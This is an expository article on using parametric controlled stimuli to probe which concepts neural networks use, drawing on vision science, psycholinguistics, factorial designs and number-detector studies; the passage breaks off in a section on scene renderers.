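# Parametric controlled stimuli as a method for probing what concepts neural networks use

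## Controlled stimuli in vision science and psycholinguistics

A controlled stimulus is an input that an experimenter builds so that one property changes while the others stay fixed or balanced. Physiologists and psychologists developed the method to study animals and people. They show a cat a bar of light at one angle and then at another, or give a reader two words of the same length but different meanings, and record how the response changes. Researchers now apply the method to neural networks to find out which concepts a network uses when it labels a photograph or continues a sentence.

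A factor is a property that the experimenter varies, and its levels are the values it takes. For example, the angle of a bar is a factor, and 30 degrees is one of its levels. Variation is parametric when the experimenter changes the level in graded steps. A confound is another property that changes with the factor and could explain the result instead.

### Bars of light and the cat's visual cortex

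In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 brain cells in forty anaesthetised cats. They projected patterns of white light onto a screen a metre and a half from each cat and measured the firing of single cells with a fine tungsten electrode.

The work had begun with an accident. In 1958 the two physiologists were showing cats circular spots, but cells in the visual cortex did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that when they slid a black dot into their instrument, a cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to a faint straight shadow cast on the retina by the edge of the glass slide, not to the dot. The edge was a confound because it had moved into place with the dot, and the two men discovered its effect only by moving the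 slide about.

By 1962 they were deliberately varying lines of light. For one common type of cell, the best stationary stimulus was a long, narrow slit of light just large enough to cover the central strip of the cell's receptive field (the region of the visual field in which light affects its firing). Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. A plot of such a cell's firing against the slit's angle has a narrow peak with steep sides. A plot of response against the levels of one factor is called a tuning curve.

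The amount of light did not explain the cell's preference for an angle. Turning a slit changes neither its area nor its brightness, and when Hubel and Wiesel lit the whole receptive field, which delivers more light than any slit, the cell responded very weakly or not at all. In the lateral geniculate body, the relay between eye and cortex, a slit moving across a cell's receptive field drew roughly the same response at every angle, so the cortical cell's preference did not come from the projector or the eye.

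Other cortical cells were selective for one factor but tolerant of changes in another. One responded to a slit almost anywhere in its receptive field, provided that the slit was horizontal. An experimenter who varied only the angle would have missed this tolerance for position, which is one reason to test combinations of factors in a factorial design.

### Matched words in reading experiments

Vision scientists can project a slit at any angle, but psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have to choose from existing words, which differ in many ways at once.

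*Emotion processing in concrete and abstract words* (2024) used eye tracking to test whether people read emotional words faster than neutral ones. Sixty-three participants each read 132 sentences. Every sentence contained one target word, which was negative, neutral or positive and either concrete (massacre, calendar, treasure) or abstract (shocking, reserved, fabulous). People look longer at long words and rare words, whatever the words mean, so the researchers matched each set of six targets for length (all six examples here have eight letters) and for how often they occur in ordinary text.

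The study also controlled the surrounding text by placing the negative, neutral and positive words of each set in the same sentence frames, which are templates with a slot for different words. Another 25 people read the beginnings of the sentences and tried to guess the next word. They almost never guessed the target, so predictability could not explain differences in reading time either. With these controls, readers spent less time on emotional words than on neutral ones, and less on concrete words than on abstract ones. The estimated effect of emotion on the time the eyes first spent on a word was 17 milliseconds for concrete words and 4 milliseconds for abstract words, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. A mismatch in word length or frequency could imitate or hide effects this small.

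Ecological validity is how well a result found with artificial stimuli holds for the inputs a system normally receives. Reading whole sentences is closer to ordinary reading than viewing single words on a screen, so *Emotion words affect eye fixations during reading* (2012) describes fluent reading as an "ecologically valid context".

Poor matching can mislead researchers, as earlier work on emotional words shows. For decades, experiments found that people respond more slowly to negative words such as "coffin" than to neutral ones such as "cotton" (Kuperman, Estes and colleagues, 2014, *Emotion and language*). Psychologists explained the delay by supposing that threatening words hold attention. In 2006, Larsen, Mercer and Balota examined 1,033 words from 32 published studies in which people had named the colour of printed words. The negative words tended to be longer and rarer than the neutral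 ones, and the delay disappeared once they controlled for these differences.

Later, better controlled studies disagreed with one another, perhaps because each controlled for a different set of properties. Kuperman and colleagues then replaced matched sets with regression, a statistical method that estimates the contribution of each property while allowing for the rest. Across 12,658 words, they found that people did respond more slowly to negative words than to positive ones, but a word's valence (its position on the scale from negative to positive) explained only about 2% of the variation in response times.

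Cutler (1981) described the general problem in *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*. Each time psycholinguists discover another influence on reading, they have another possible confound to match in every later experiment, and fewer words satisfy all the conditions. In her subtitle, she asked whether anyone would still be able to run a psycholinguistic experiment in 1990.

Researchers still run matched experiments, and now match words on more properties. Crossfield and Damian (2021), in *The role of valence in word processing*, matched neutral, positive and negative words on 26 characteristics. Participants had an advantage with positive words when deciding whether a string of letters was a word, but valence alone had no significant effect when they named colours. The University of South Carolina's *SCOPE*, a database of word properties, now contains more than 250 variables. Nobody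 matches on all of them, and common practice is much looser. *The Elephant in the Room* reviewed 116 brain-measurement studies of figurative language, of which 86 controlled for the length of their materials and 69 for frequency. A non-significant difference in frequency between two word lists also doesn't prove that the lists match, because a test on a few dozen words can easily miss a real difference. Researchers have to judge which properties matter for their question, and later work can show that they judged wrongly.

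### Neural networks as experimental subjects

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through layers of simple computing elements called units. A typical unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit many examples. Nobody writes concepts such as "edge" or "plural" into the weights, so researchers have to look for them afterwards.

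An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category it knows. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every next token, which may be a word or part of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives its string probability:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

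Each term is the probability of a word given the words before it. If a model gives the three words of a short sentence probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, the string probability is 0.001. The product becomes tiny for long sentences, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives about −6.9 in this example with natural logarithms. Length and frequency are again confounds, because each added word multiplies the string probability by at most one and rare words tend to have low probabilities. Two sentences therefore need to be matched in much the same way for a language model as for a human reader.

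*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the study of single units back to the cat experiments. A common way to study a unit is to collect the nine photographs that activate it most. But photographs contain many things, so if a picture of a bird on a branch activates the unit strongly, either the bird or the branch may be responsible. An experimenter with controlled stimuli can show the bird and the branch separately.

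Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, suggest treating a network like a human participant who arrives at the laboratory already shaped by experience. A network is easier to test in several respects. It does not tire, and only computing time limits the number of trials. Its trials can also be kept independent. In colour-naming experiments that Crossfield and Damian discuss, a negative word slowed people's response to the neutral word that came next. A network with fixed weights carries nothing over between stimuli if each is run separately.

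Access to a network's internals makes a larger difference. Hubel and Wiesel had so little time that they studied 117 of their 233 "simple" cells mainly with moving stimuli, without mapping each receptive field in full. Someone who has a network's weights can record every unit's response to every stimulus, then set an activation to zero or another value and rerun the same input. Neuroscientists can intervene in brains too, but usually with less precision.

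These advantages have limits. Companies often offer their models only through an interface that returns outputs, so outsiders cannot record from the network or intervene on it. Even a million trials on one network test only one subject, and a second network with different training may behave differently.

### Responding to a factor, encoding it and using it

Suppose a language model rates how gloomy sentences are, and it rates sentences containing "massacre" higher than the same sentences with "calendar" in its place. A researcher might conclude that the output changes with valence, that the model encodes valence, or that it uses valence to produce the rating. People often treat these as one claim, though each needs its own evidence.

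A researcher can test the claim about output without access to the model's internals, by putting matched words into the same templates and checking whether the ratings follow valence from level to level. If they do, some difference between the words is affecting the output. The better the words are matched, the more confidently the researcher can say that this difference is valence.

A concept is encoded if a researcher can read it from the activations. A tuning curve is evidence of this for a single unit. For many units together, researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple model that learns from labelled examples to predict the property from a weighted sum of activations, and then test it on new examples. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why the probe should be simple. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity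 in the retina, although the retina does not recognise objects, a problem neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A flexible probe can even memorise random labels, in which case its success is little evidence about the network. A linear probe roughly approximates what the next layer could easily extract. It can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so its failure does not prove that a concept is absent.

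A network can encode a property without using it. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a property at random into half of the inputs, and probes could decode it although it was irrelevant to the task. Likewise, the orientation curves from the cat's cortex do not show that the cat relies on those cells to see a line. A model uses a concept if changing the concept inside the model changes the output. To test this, the researcher finds the pattern of activations that carries the property, removes or alters it, and checks whether the output shifts as expected. In the example, replacing the valence pattern for "massacre" with the one for "calendar" should make the rating less gloomy, and an equally large change to an unrelated pattern should not. A positive result still does not show how the model uses the property. For example, removing information about parts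 of speech from an early layer would harm a language model's performance even if the model processed parts of speech several layers later.

An intervention does not correct for badly matched stimuli, either. If the negative words in the experiment were also rarer, a probe trained on them may have learned to detect rarity. Altering the pattern the probe found could then change the rating, and the researcher would conclude that the model uses valence when the experiment had shown that it uses word frequency.

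To show that the model uses valence itself, the researcher has to separate valence from word frequency. The rating should follow valence among words of equal frequency and stay much the same when only frequency changes. A common negative word should still get a more negative rating than a rare positive one. The result should also hold for material that wasn't used to train the probe, including sentences that describe something grim without using any negative words. The intervention has to change the rating while leaving the model's sensitivity to frequency intact. Even after ruling out frequency, the researcher may still face Cutler's problem if someone discovers another confounding property.

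## Designing a stimulus set and separating its factors

### From a question to a set of images

Suppose a researcher suspects that an image classifier recognises mugs only when they stand upright. The factor to vary is pose. Rotating a whole photograph would also turn the table and shadows, so the researcher puts a computer model of a mug into a virtual scene and turns only the mug.

The next step is to list everything else that could vary with pose. An upside-down mug may cover fewer pixels or reflect the light differently. In internet photographs, the background would probably change too, since people leave mugs upside down on draining boards more often than on desks.

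The researcher then fixes, balances or randomises each property on the list. Using one lamp in every scene fixes the lighting, although the result may then hold only for that lamp. Showing every pose against every background equally often balances the background, but requires more images. Matching words for length is also balancing. Choosing the mug's position at random suits properties with too many values to balance, but in a small set the upside-down mugs may still end up nearer the edge. Some properties can't be controlled in any of these ways. For example, turning a mug changes its outline, and the researcher can only measure that change and allow for it in the analysis.

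Testing a factor at two levels can reveal a difference but not the shape of a tuning curve, and widely spaced levels can miss a peak as narrow as those of Hubel and Wiesel's cells. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, count objects. It used the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. After 5, each number is roughly one and a half times the one before, which suits a task where people's ability to tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio.

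Finally, the researcher measures the finished images to check that the manipulation changed only what it was meant to change. For every picture, Fu and colleagues recorded the objects' area, positions and spacing, and the area of their convex hull (the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all of them). The researcher can also train a very simple model to guess the pose from the picture's brightness alone, and if it succeeds, brightness is a confound.

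### Main effects and interactions

The researcher now tests two poses against two backgrounds, a 2 by 2 factorial design. These accuracies are invented:

| | Usual background | Odd background |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pose | 90% | 80% |
| Odd pose | 60% | 20% |

A main effect is the difference that one factor makes, averaged over the levels of the other. An interaction is how much the effect of one factor changes with the level of the other.

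Main effect of pose: (90 + 80)/2 − (60 + 20)/2 = 85 − 40 = 45 points

Main effect of background: (90 + 60)/2 − (80 + 20)/2 = 75 − 50 = 25 points

Interaction: (60 − 20) − (90 − 80) = 40 − 10 = 30 points

A researcher who changed one factor at a time would never test the bottom right cell. The odd background alone lowers the score by 10 points and the odd pose alone lowers it by 30. If the two effects added, the score with both would be 90 − 10 − 30 = 50%. The classifier scores 20%, and the 30-point difference is the interaction. The main effect of pose is also a poor summary, because the odd pose lowers the score by 30 points against the usual background and by 60 against the odd one.

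The size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so many researchers work with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The odds in the first cell are 9 to 1. The unusual background multiplies them by 4/9 and the unusual pose by 1/6, which together predict odds of 2 to 3, or 40% correct. The classifier's accuracy is still below the prediction, but by 20 percentage points instead of 30. A smaller interaction could disappear when the scale changes.

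Interactions also need more data than main effects. With 100 independent images in each cell, the standard error of the interaction (its typical error from the chance choice of images) is about 8 points, so a 30-point interaction would be very unlikely to arise by chance. With ten images per cell, the standard error is about 25 points, so the same result could easily be due to chance.

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) extends this arithmetic to more factors and levels. For each factor, it compares the variation between the levels' averages with the variation within levels. The ratio of the first to the second, F, is close to 1 on average if the factor has no effect.

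Fu and colleagues crossed six ways of drawing the objects with three kinds of object and 12 numbers, and made 50 images of each combination, for a total of 10,800. In their ANOVA of accuracy, the choice of model explained about a third of the variation left after setting aside the other factors in the analysis, while the way of drawing explained 0.5% and the kind of object 0.1%. These shares depend on which levels of each factor the researchers chose. The seven models ranged from 16% to 84% accuracy, and the drawing conditions would have looked more important if the models had been closer in accuracy. The ANOVA also left out number as a factor, although the accuracy of the four best models fell from 95% for one to four objects to 52% for 20 to 100.

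### Dot arrays and linked factors

Some factors cannot vary alone, however carefully someone builds the images. If a picture contains n dots, each of area a, the total area of the dots is

T = n × a

Doubling the number of dots must change either the area of each dot or the total area of the dots. It must also change either the average space per dot or the area of the field that holds the dots, because the field's area equals the number of dots times the average space per dot.

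Holding one property of the stimuli constant can make another vary with the concept being tested. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) used six stimulus sets showing one to nine items. In one set, every picture had the same number of black pixels. But if the items are circles, nine small circles have three times the total circumference of one large circle with the same total area, so a network could use edge length instead of number. Another set therefore held total circumference constant. In that set, nine circles cover only a ninth of the area that one circle does.

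Fu and colleagues had the same difficulty. In their baseline condition every object measured 50 by 50 pixels, so the total area rose with number. In another condition they kept the total area at 250,000 pixels, and the average accuracy of the three weakest models rose from 20% to 32%. But object size then depended on number, from 500 by 500 pixels for a single object down to the baseline size for 100 objects. Comparing the two conditions therefore can't show whether the models did better because the total area no longer varied, because most of the objects were larger and easier to see, or because the models could use object size to infer the number.

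DeWind and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the approximate number system*, proposed a remedy. Instead of looking for pictures that differ in number alone, they varied three independent dimensions and estimated how much each one influences a person's choice. DeWind (2014), in *The Neural Basis of the Number Sense*, derives the dimensions by taking logarithms, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

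log T = log n + log a

The second dimension, Size, has to change the dots without changing their number. DeWind defines it as the total area times the area of one dot:

log Size = log T + log a

Spacing is defined similarly, as the field area times the space per dot. Eight dots of area 100 have a total area of 800, so their Size is 800 × 100 = 80,000. Sixteen dots with the same Size have an area of about 71 each and a total area of about 1,131. The area of each dot has shrunk by a factor of √2, and the total area has grown by the same factor. Although both areas change, number and Size can take any combination of values.

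A participant sees two arrays and chooses the one with more dots. The model gives each pair a score:

score = b₀ + b₁ log(n₁/n₂) + b₂ log(Size₁/Size₂) + b₃ log(Spacing₁/Spacing₂)

An S-shaped function turns the score into the probability of choosing the first array. If someone judges only by number, b₁ is positive and b₂ and b₃ are zero. If someone judges by total area, b₁ and b₂ are equal, because log T is the average of log n and log Size. The weights therefore also show how closely the choices follow properties that are not in the equation, such as total area.

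DeWind and colleagues fitted the model to the choices of 20 adults. Size or spacing biased every adult to some extent, but for 18 of them, number was the best single explanation of their choices.

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, gave the same comparisons to 40 people and 144 neural networks. The networks first learned to reproduce the statistics of dot images without labels. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the networks' activations to pick the array with more dots. The weights fitted to the choices define a direction in the space of number, Size and Spacing, and the smaller the angle between that direction and a property, the more closely the choices follow that property. People's choices were 11 degrees from number and 18 from the total perimeter of the dots. After one pass through the training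 images, the networks' choices were 16 degrees from number and 12 from perimeter. After 200 passes, they were 4 degrees from number and 16 from perimeter.

Total perimeter is hard to rule out as an alternative to number. For round dots, its logarithm is ¾ log n + ¼ log Size plus a constant, so its direction is only 18 degrees from that of number, whereas total area is 45 degrees away. A few poorly chosen images could therefore make a perimeter detector look like a number detector. The classifier was also trained on correct answers about number, so its choices show what a linear readout can extract from networks that had no use for number themselves.

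### Number detectors in image networks

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for a representation of number in a network trained only to name the objects in photographs. They showed it three sets of images containing between 1 and 30 dots. The first set had dots of about the same size in random positions, the second kept the dots' total area and the average distance between them constant, and the third varied the shapes of the items and, for more than four items, kept their convex hull constant. Each set had seven images for each of 16 numbers, for a total of 336 images.

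The researchers counted a unit as number-selective if an ANOVA found a significant effect of number (p < 0.01) but no significant effect of stimulus set and no significant interaction. A unit whose response depended on total area, for example, should respond differently in the set where total area was constant. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria. Their tuning curves peaked at particular numbers, much like those of neurons in monkeys. A small network trained only on these units' activations correctly classified 81% of image pairs as having the same or different numbers of dots, compared with 50% for guessing.

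To count as selective, a unit must show an effect in one of these tests and no effect in the other two, and effects are easier to miss with few images. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more images. The share of selective units fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. They concluded that the network had no number sense and that the original result came from the small sample.

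That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If no unit responded to number at all, roughly 376 units would still pass a threshold of 0.01 by chance, about a tenth of what Nasr and colleagues found. With more images, the test also detects very slight effects of stimulus set, so a unit that responds strongly to number fails if it also responds faintly to area. Zhang and Wu did show that some units can pass with large samples. In a network they trained to classify number, 68% of units were selective, and about 60% still were with 100 images per combination. The object-recognition network did not have a comparable share of selective units.

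A different objection is that a unit can pass the test even if its network has not learned to recognise objects. Zhang and Wu gave a network random weights, showed it the original number of images and found that 12.8% of its units were number-selective, more than in the trained network. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights of the trained network AlexNet, which destroys what it has learned, and also found units tuned to number. Zhang and Wu regarded such units as proof that the test was faulty, while Jang and colleagues regarded them as a possible origin of the number sense in newborn animals.

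The number of selective units may also be the wrong thing to measure. *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) used 16,000 test images of rendered everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts, instead of dots. Only 0.39% of units were selective in a network trained to recognise objects, and 0.05% in one trained to classify number. The number-trained network still classified number well above chance, even for kinds of object absent from its training set. It probably spreads the information over many units, none of which passes the selectivity test alone. The paper also cites an experiment on an object-trained network in which excluding the selective units improved the decoding of number.

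In the newest re-test, *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared whole layers using stimuli whose factors conflict. They found selective units in both an untrained AlexNet (7.7%) and one trained on photographs (5.7%). Linear classifiers trained on the activations identified which of two arrays had more dots with 84.5% accuracy for the untrained network and 85.4% for the trained one. By these measures, training made little difference.

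The researchers then mixed white and black dots and trained a classifier to pick the array with the higher proportion of white ones. Number and proportion are also linked, since the number of white dots is the total number of dots times the proportion. But the array with the higher proportion can have fewer white dots, as when one array has six white dots out of eight and the other has ten out of twenty. When number and proportion conflicted in this way, accuracy was 49.9% for the untrained network, about chance, and 60.6% for the trained one.

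Accuracy on conflict trials alone can mislead. A network that Cho and colleagues trained on images of random noise scored 72.5% on these trials, better than the network trained on photographs. But it scored only 52.3% when number and proportion agreed, and 56.4% overall, against 75.2% for the photograph-trained network. Cho and colleagues also altered the activations directly. Changing the angle between the patterns for number and proportion changed how much removing one quantity impaired a decoder of the other. Since the researchers had trained these decoders themselves, the experiment shows how the network encodes the two quantities, but not whether it uses either one to recognise objects.

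### Many prompts from few templates

A stimulus set is a sample, and a different sample might give a different result. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1973) criticised experimenters who tested whether a result would hold for new participants but not whether it would hold for new words. They made claims about language in general but treated their few dozen words as a fixed effect, as though these were the only words they wanted to draw conclusions about. Repeating the experiment with new participants and the same words would not correct this mistake.

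Experiments on language models often have the same weakness, because a program can put hundreds of words into a handful of templates. Suppose a researcher puts 200 different word pairs into each of five templates, making 1,000 pairs of prompts. The model's scores for the two prompts in a pair differ by 4 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 within each template. (These numbers are invented too.) If all the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 20/√1000, or about 0.6 points, and the effect would look very secure.

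But suppose the average effects in the five templates are 8, 7, 6, 1 and −2 points. A mixed-effects model allows for such differences. For pair i in template j, the difference in score is

dᵢⱼ = β + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here β is the average effect over all the templates the researcher might have written, vⱼ is the amount by which template j departs from it, and eᵢⱼ is the variation left over. The model treats β as fixed and vⱼ as random, meaning that each vⱼ is a draw from a population with standard deviation τ. With J templates, m pairs in each and a standard deviation of σ for e, the standard error of β is

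SE = √(τ²/J + σ²/(J × m))

In the example, τ is about 4.1, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 0.6. With only five templates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 9.3, so the effect could be zero. Another 200 pairs per template would barely reduce the standard error, because adding pairs affects only the second term. Five more templates would reduce the standard error to about 1.4 points. If the researcher used the same word pairs in every template, the statistical model would need another random term for the pairs.

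Five templates are also too few for a good estimate of τ, and templates that one person writes quickly are not really a random sample of possible wordings. A researcher who makes claims only about those five can leave out the random term. The same reasoning applies to pictures. Fu and colleagues' 10,800 images cover many arrangements but only three kinds of object to count (apples, butterflies and human figures). It also applies to networks, which is why Cho and colleagues trained 20 copies of AlexNet from different starting weights for their main comparison.

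### Designed experiments on vision models

Crossing every level of every factor soon becomes impractical. Five factors with two levels each require 32 combinations, and ten require 1,024. Statisticians have long used fractional factorial designs, which test a planned selection of the combinations. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes using these designs to find what a vision model has failed to learn, and then generating training images to fill those gaps.

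Sarkar's example tests five factors with eight combinations. Three factors, A, B and C, take all eight combinations of their two levels, coded as +1 and −1. The other two are products of these, D = A × B and E = A × C. Using fewer combinations can make an interaction between two factors look like the effect of a third. Suppose the researcher in the mug example adds lighting as a third factor but tests only four combinations, with bright light when pose and background are both usual or both odd, and dim light otherwise. Average accuracy is (90 + 20)/2 = 55% in bright light and (80 + 60)/2 = 70% in dim light. Bright light would appear to lower accuracy by 15 points even if lighting had no effect, because the interaction between pose and background would produce the same difference.

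Sarkar describes the main effects in the eight-combination design as unconfounded, but the design confounds D with the interaction of A and B. With five factors, separating main effects from two-factor interactions would require 16 combinations. The error does not affect the reported results, because Sarkar ran the analyses on larger balanced sets of images instead.

The main experiment used dSprites, a collection of simple shapes that vary in scale, orientation and position. Sarkar trained a network to identify the shapes, using 30,000 images with two deliberate faults. Squares always appeared on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the shapes took only 5 of the 40 possible orientations. The network correctly identified the shape in 49.9% of balanced test images. Sarkar ran a separate ANOVA of the network's errors for each factor. Both orientation (F = 45.9) and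 horizontal position (F = 2.1) had significant effects. Sarkar reports that the method found both faults.

The evidence for the position fault is weak. Scale, which Sarkar had not biased, had a higher F of 5.8, perhaps because small shapes are harder to recognise, and vertical position was also significant, with an F of 1.5. By the study's own rule, both should count as shortcuts. The method also has trouble detecting this kind of fault. Suppose a network relies on position alone and labels everything on the left a square. In a balanced set, it is right a third of the time on the left, in the middle and on the right, so position has no main effect. The shortcut appears only as an interaction between shape and position, which an ANOVA of one factor at a time cannot detect. Sarkar acknowledges that settings with strong interactions may need a fuller analysis.

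Training on 3,000 images aimed at the two faults raised accuracy to 79.0%, while training on images drawn at random from the full range of shapes, positions and orientations raised it to 82.4%. The diagnosis can help explain a failure, but in this case random sampling produced a better training set.

In a second experiment, Sarkar trained a network to outline objects in rendered scenes that all had a plain background, then tested it on varied scenes. Background complexity had by far the largest F, at 89.8. Further training with a penalty for responding to the faulty factors reduced this to 9.8, but F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar interprets the rise as sensitivity moving from one factor to another, but it may partly reflect how F is calculated. The network's score had risen from 0.948 to 0.998 out of 1, and when few errors remain, a tiny difference between camera angles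 can be large compared with the variation within each angle.

Sarkar's last experiment tested for a fault in the images. In one version of an image generator, changing the drawing style also changed the shape's size, making it 30% larger in one style and 21% smaller in another. F was 7.1 for style and 3.6 for size with this version, compared with 2.4 and 11.4 with a correct version. A researcher with only the faulty generator could not make this comparison, but could find the fault more directly by measuring the shapes in each style.

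## Parametric shapes and rendered scenes

### Silhouettes and single units

A silhouette has an outline but no texture, colour or background, so it is more complex than a bar of light but much simpler than a photograph. In 2001, Pasupathy and Connor used 51 silhouettes, each shown at up to eight rotations (362 stimuli in total), to study V4, an area midway along the monkey's visual pathway. Many V4 cells responded to a particular kind of bend in the outline, such as a sharp point, but only when it was on a particular side of the shape.

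Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed the same 362 shapes to AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories. Each of AlexNet's first five layers applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so most units in those layers are copies of others at different positions. The researchers tested one copy of each distinct unit in those layers and every unit in the last three, for a total of 22,096 units.

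They described every outline as a list of bends. A bend's curvature, c, runs from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp point, and its angular position, a, is its direction from the centre of the shape. The angular position and curvature (APC) model predicts a unit's response to shape i from the shape's bends, numbered j:

Rᵢ = k × maxⱼ [exp(−(cᵢⱼ − μc)² / 2σc²) × exp(−(aᵢⱼ − μa)² / 2σa²)]

The two exponentials are bell-shaped tuning curves. The first peaks at the unit's preferred curvature, μc, and the second at its preferred angle, μa, while σc and σa set their widths. A bend has to match both preferences to produce a large response. The unit's response depends only on the best-matching bend, and k sets its scale.

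One unit in the second layer preferred a sharp point (μc = 1.0, σc = 0.39) at the upper left (μa = 135°, σa = 23°). The bracket equals 1 for a sharp point in exactly that place. It falls to about 0.15 if the point moves 45 degrees around the shape, and to about 0.20 if a gentle bulge of curvature 0.3 replaces the point in the same place.

To fit the model, the researchers tried 16 values of each of the four parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. The correlation for this unit was 0.78. The median was 0.48 for 109 V4 cells and somewhat higher for AlexNet's layers, except the first. But brain cells' responses to the same stimulus vary, which lowers their correlations. After a correction for this noise, V4's median was higher than any layer's.

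To test whether a search through so many combinations would find a good fit to any responses, the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, and the correlations almost disappeared. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none had correlations as high as those of the trained network's best units. The comparison excludes the 13% of units that did not respond to any of the shapes and another 7% that responded to just one.

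A unit with a good fit might still be responding to a line that happens to cross one spot in the image. The researchers therefore moved the shapes about and measured translation invariance, which is how far a unit keeps the same preferences at different positions:

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i, and the sums run over all pairs of different positions. TI is 1 if the pattern of responses across shapes is the same at every position, even if the responses are weaker at some positions, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The second-layer unit had a TI of 0.70. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but it responded most strongly to quite different shapes.

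The fit to the APC model improved modestly from layer to layer, and translation invariance (TI) improved a great deal. Only the last four of the eight layers had a median TI close to or above the median for 39 V4 cells. The best unit on both measures was in the seventh layer, with a correlation of 0.77 and a TI of 0.91. The highest values in V4 were 0.80 and 0.97, from different cells.

A reviewer of *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* objected, in comments published with the paper, that position invariance was no surprise because convolutional networks are designed for it. The network with random weights is a good answer to this objection, because it has the same architecture but units in its last three layers rarely reached the trained network's median TI.

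### What photographs added

Pospisil and colleagues then took the ten units in each layer that best combined the two properties and found which of 50,000 test photographs activated them most. They also traced each response back to the parts of the photograph that produced it.

The second-layer unit that seemed to prefer points at the upper left turned out to respond to lines at one angle. Similar units responded equally well to the edge of an object and to the fabric of a bedspread or a chair cushion. The photographs revealed this, but the silhouettes could not have, because every line in a silhouette is the edge of an object.

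In the third to fifth layers, the photographs were more often consistent with the APC model. One unit responded to the lower edges of pale objects, particularly dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. Other units responded to whole circles, and one responded most strongly to vehicle wheels. Using white shapes on black probably favoured units that respond more strongly to bright objects, as the researchers acknowledge.

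In the last layer, each unit is the score for one category. The ten most APC-like units were for five animals with pointed ears or horns, such as the red wolf and the impala, and five rounded objects, such as golf balls and bathing caps. Outline therefore affects these scores in the expected direction, but the effect is small. The best photograph activated these units more than eight times as strongly as the best silhouette, compared with about twice as strongly in the second to fourth layers. The best of 50,000 photographs would probably produce a stronger response than the best of 362 shapes anyway, but this applies to every layer, so it cannot explain the increase. These units seem to depend on texture, colour or context as well as shape.

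### Curve detectors

A single arc has little besides an orientation and a radius, so a researcher can plot a unit's response against each. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Curve Detectors* for a family of units in InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. Each unit responded to arcs near one orientation, and together they covered every orientation. Cammarata and colleagues also used synthetic arcs to test whether the responses persisted through changes that should not matter to a curve detector, and regarded these experiments as their most compelling evidence of invariance.

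Synthetic arcs cannot show whether a curve detector also responds to things that aren't curves. The photographs that activate it most are not enough either, because they might all show curves while many of the moderate responses, which are much more common, are to something else, such as fur. The researchers therefore classified photographs from across the range of activations. The detector often responded weakly to straight edges and angles, which they considered a natural by-product of how the network detects curves. They concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

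*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another family of units in InceptionV1, which respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. They respond to this change even within an object, but because it often occurs at an object's edge, a few photographs could suggest that the units detect object boundaries. The researchers plotted tuning curves to measure the response to the change itself.

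Tuning curves can also test an explanation of how a unit works. *Curve Circuits* (2021) uses the weights of InceptionV1 to explain how it detects curves, and describes a small network whose weights were set by hand based on that explanation. The artificial units' responses to synthetic curves approximated those of the original units across a range of radii and orientations.

Plotting the whole family together can reveal gaps in it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found gaps between the orientations that neighbouring units preferred. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features responded to synthetic curves in the gaps, so the network also encoded those orientations, but in patterns spread over several units.

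### How a renderer builds a scene

A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene. It represents an object as a mesh, a list of small triangles that make up its surface, with images called textures wrapped around them. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write the description as

φ = {V, T, B, C, L}

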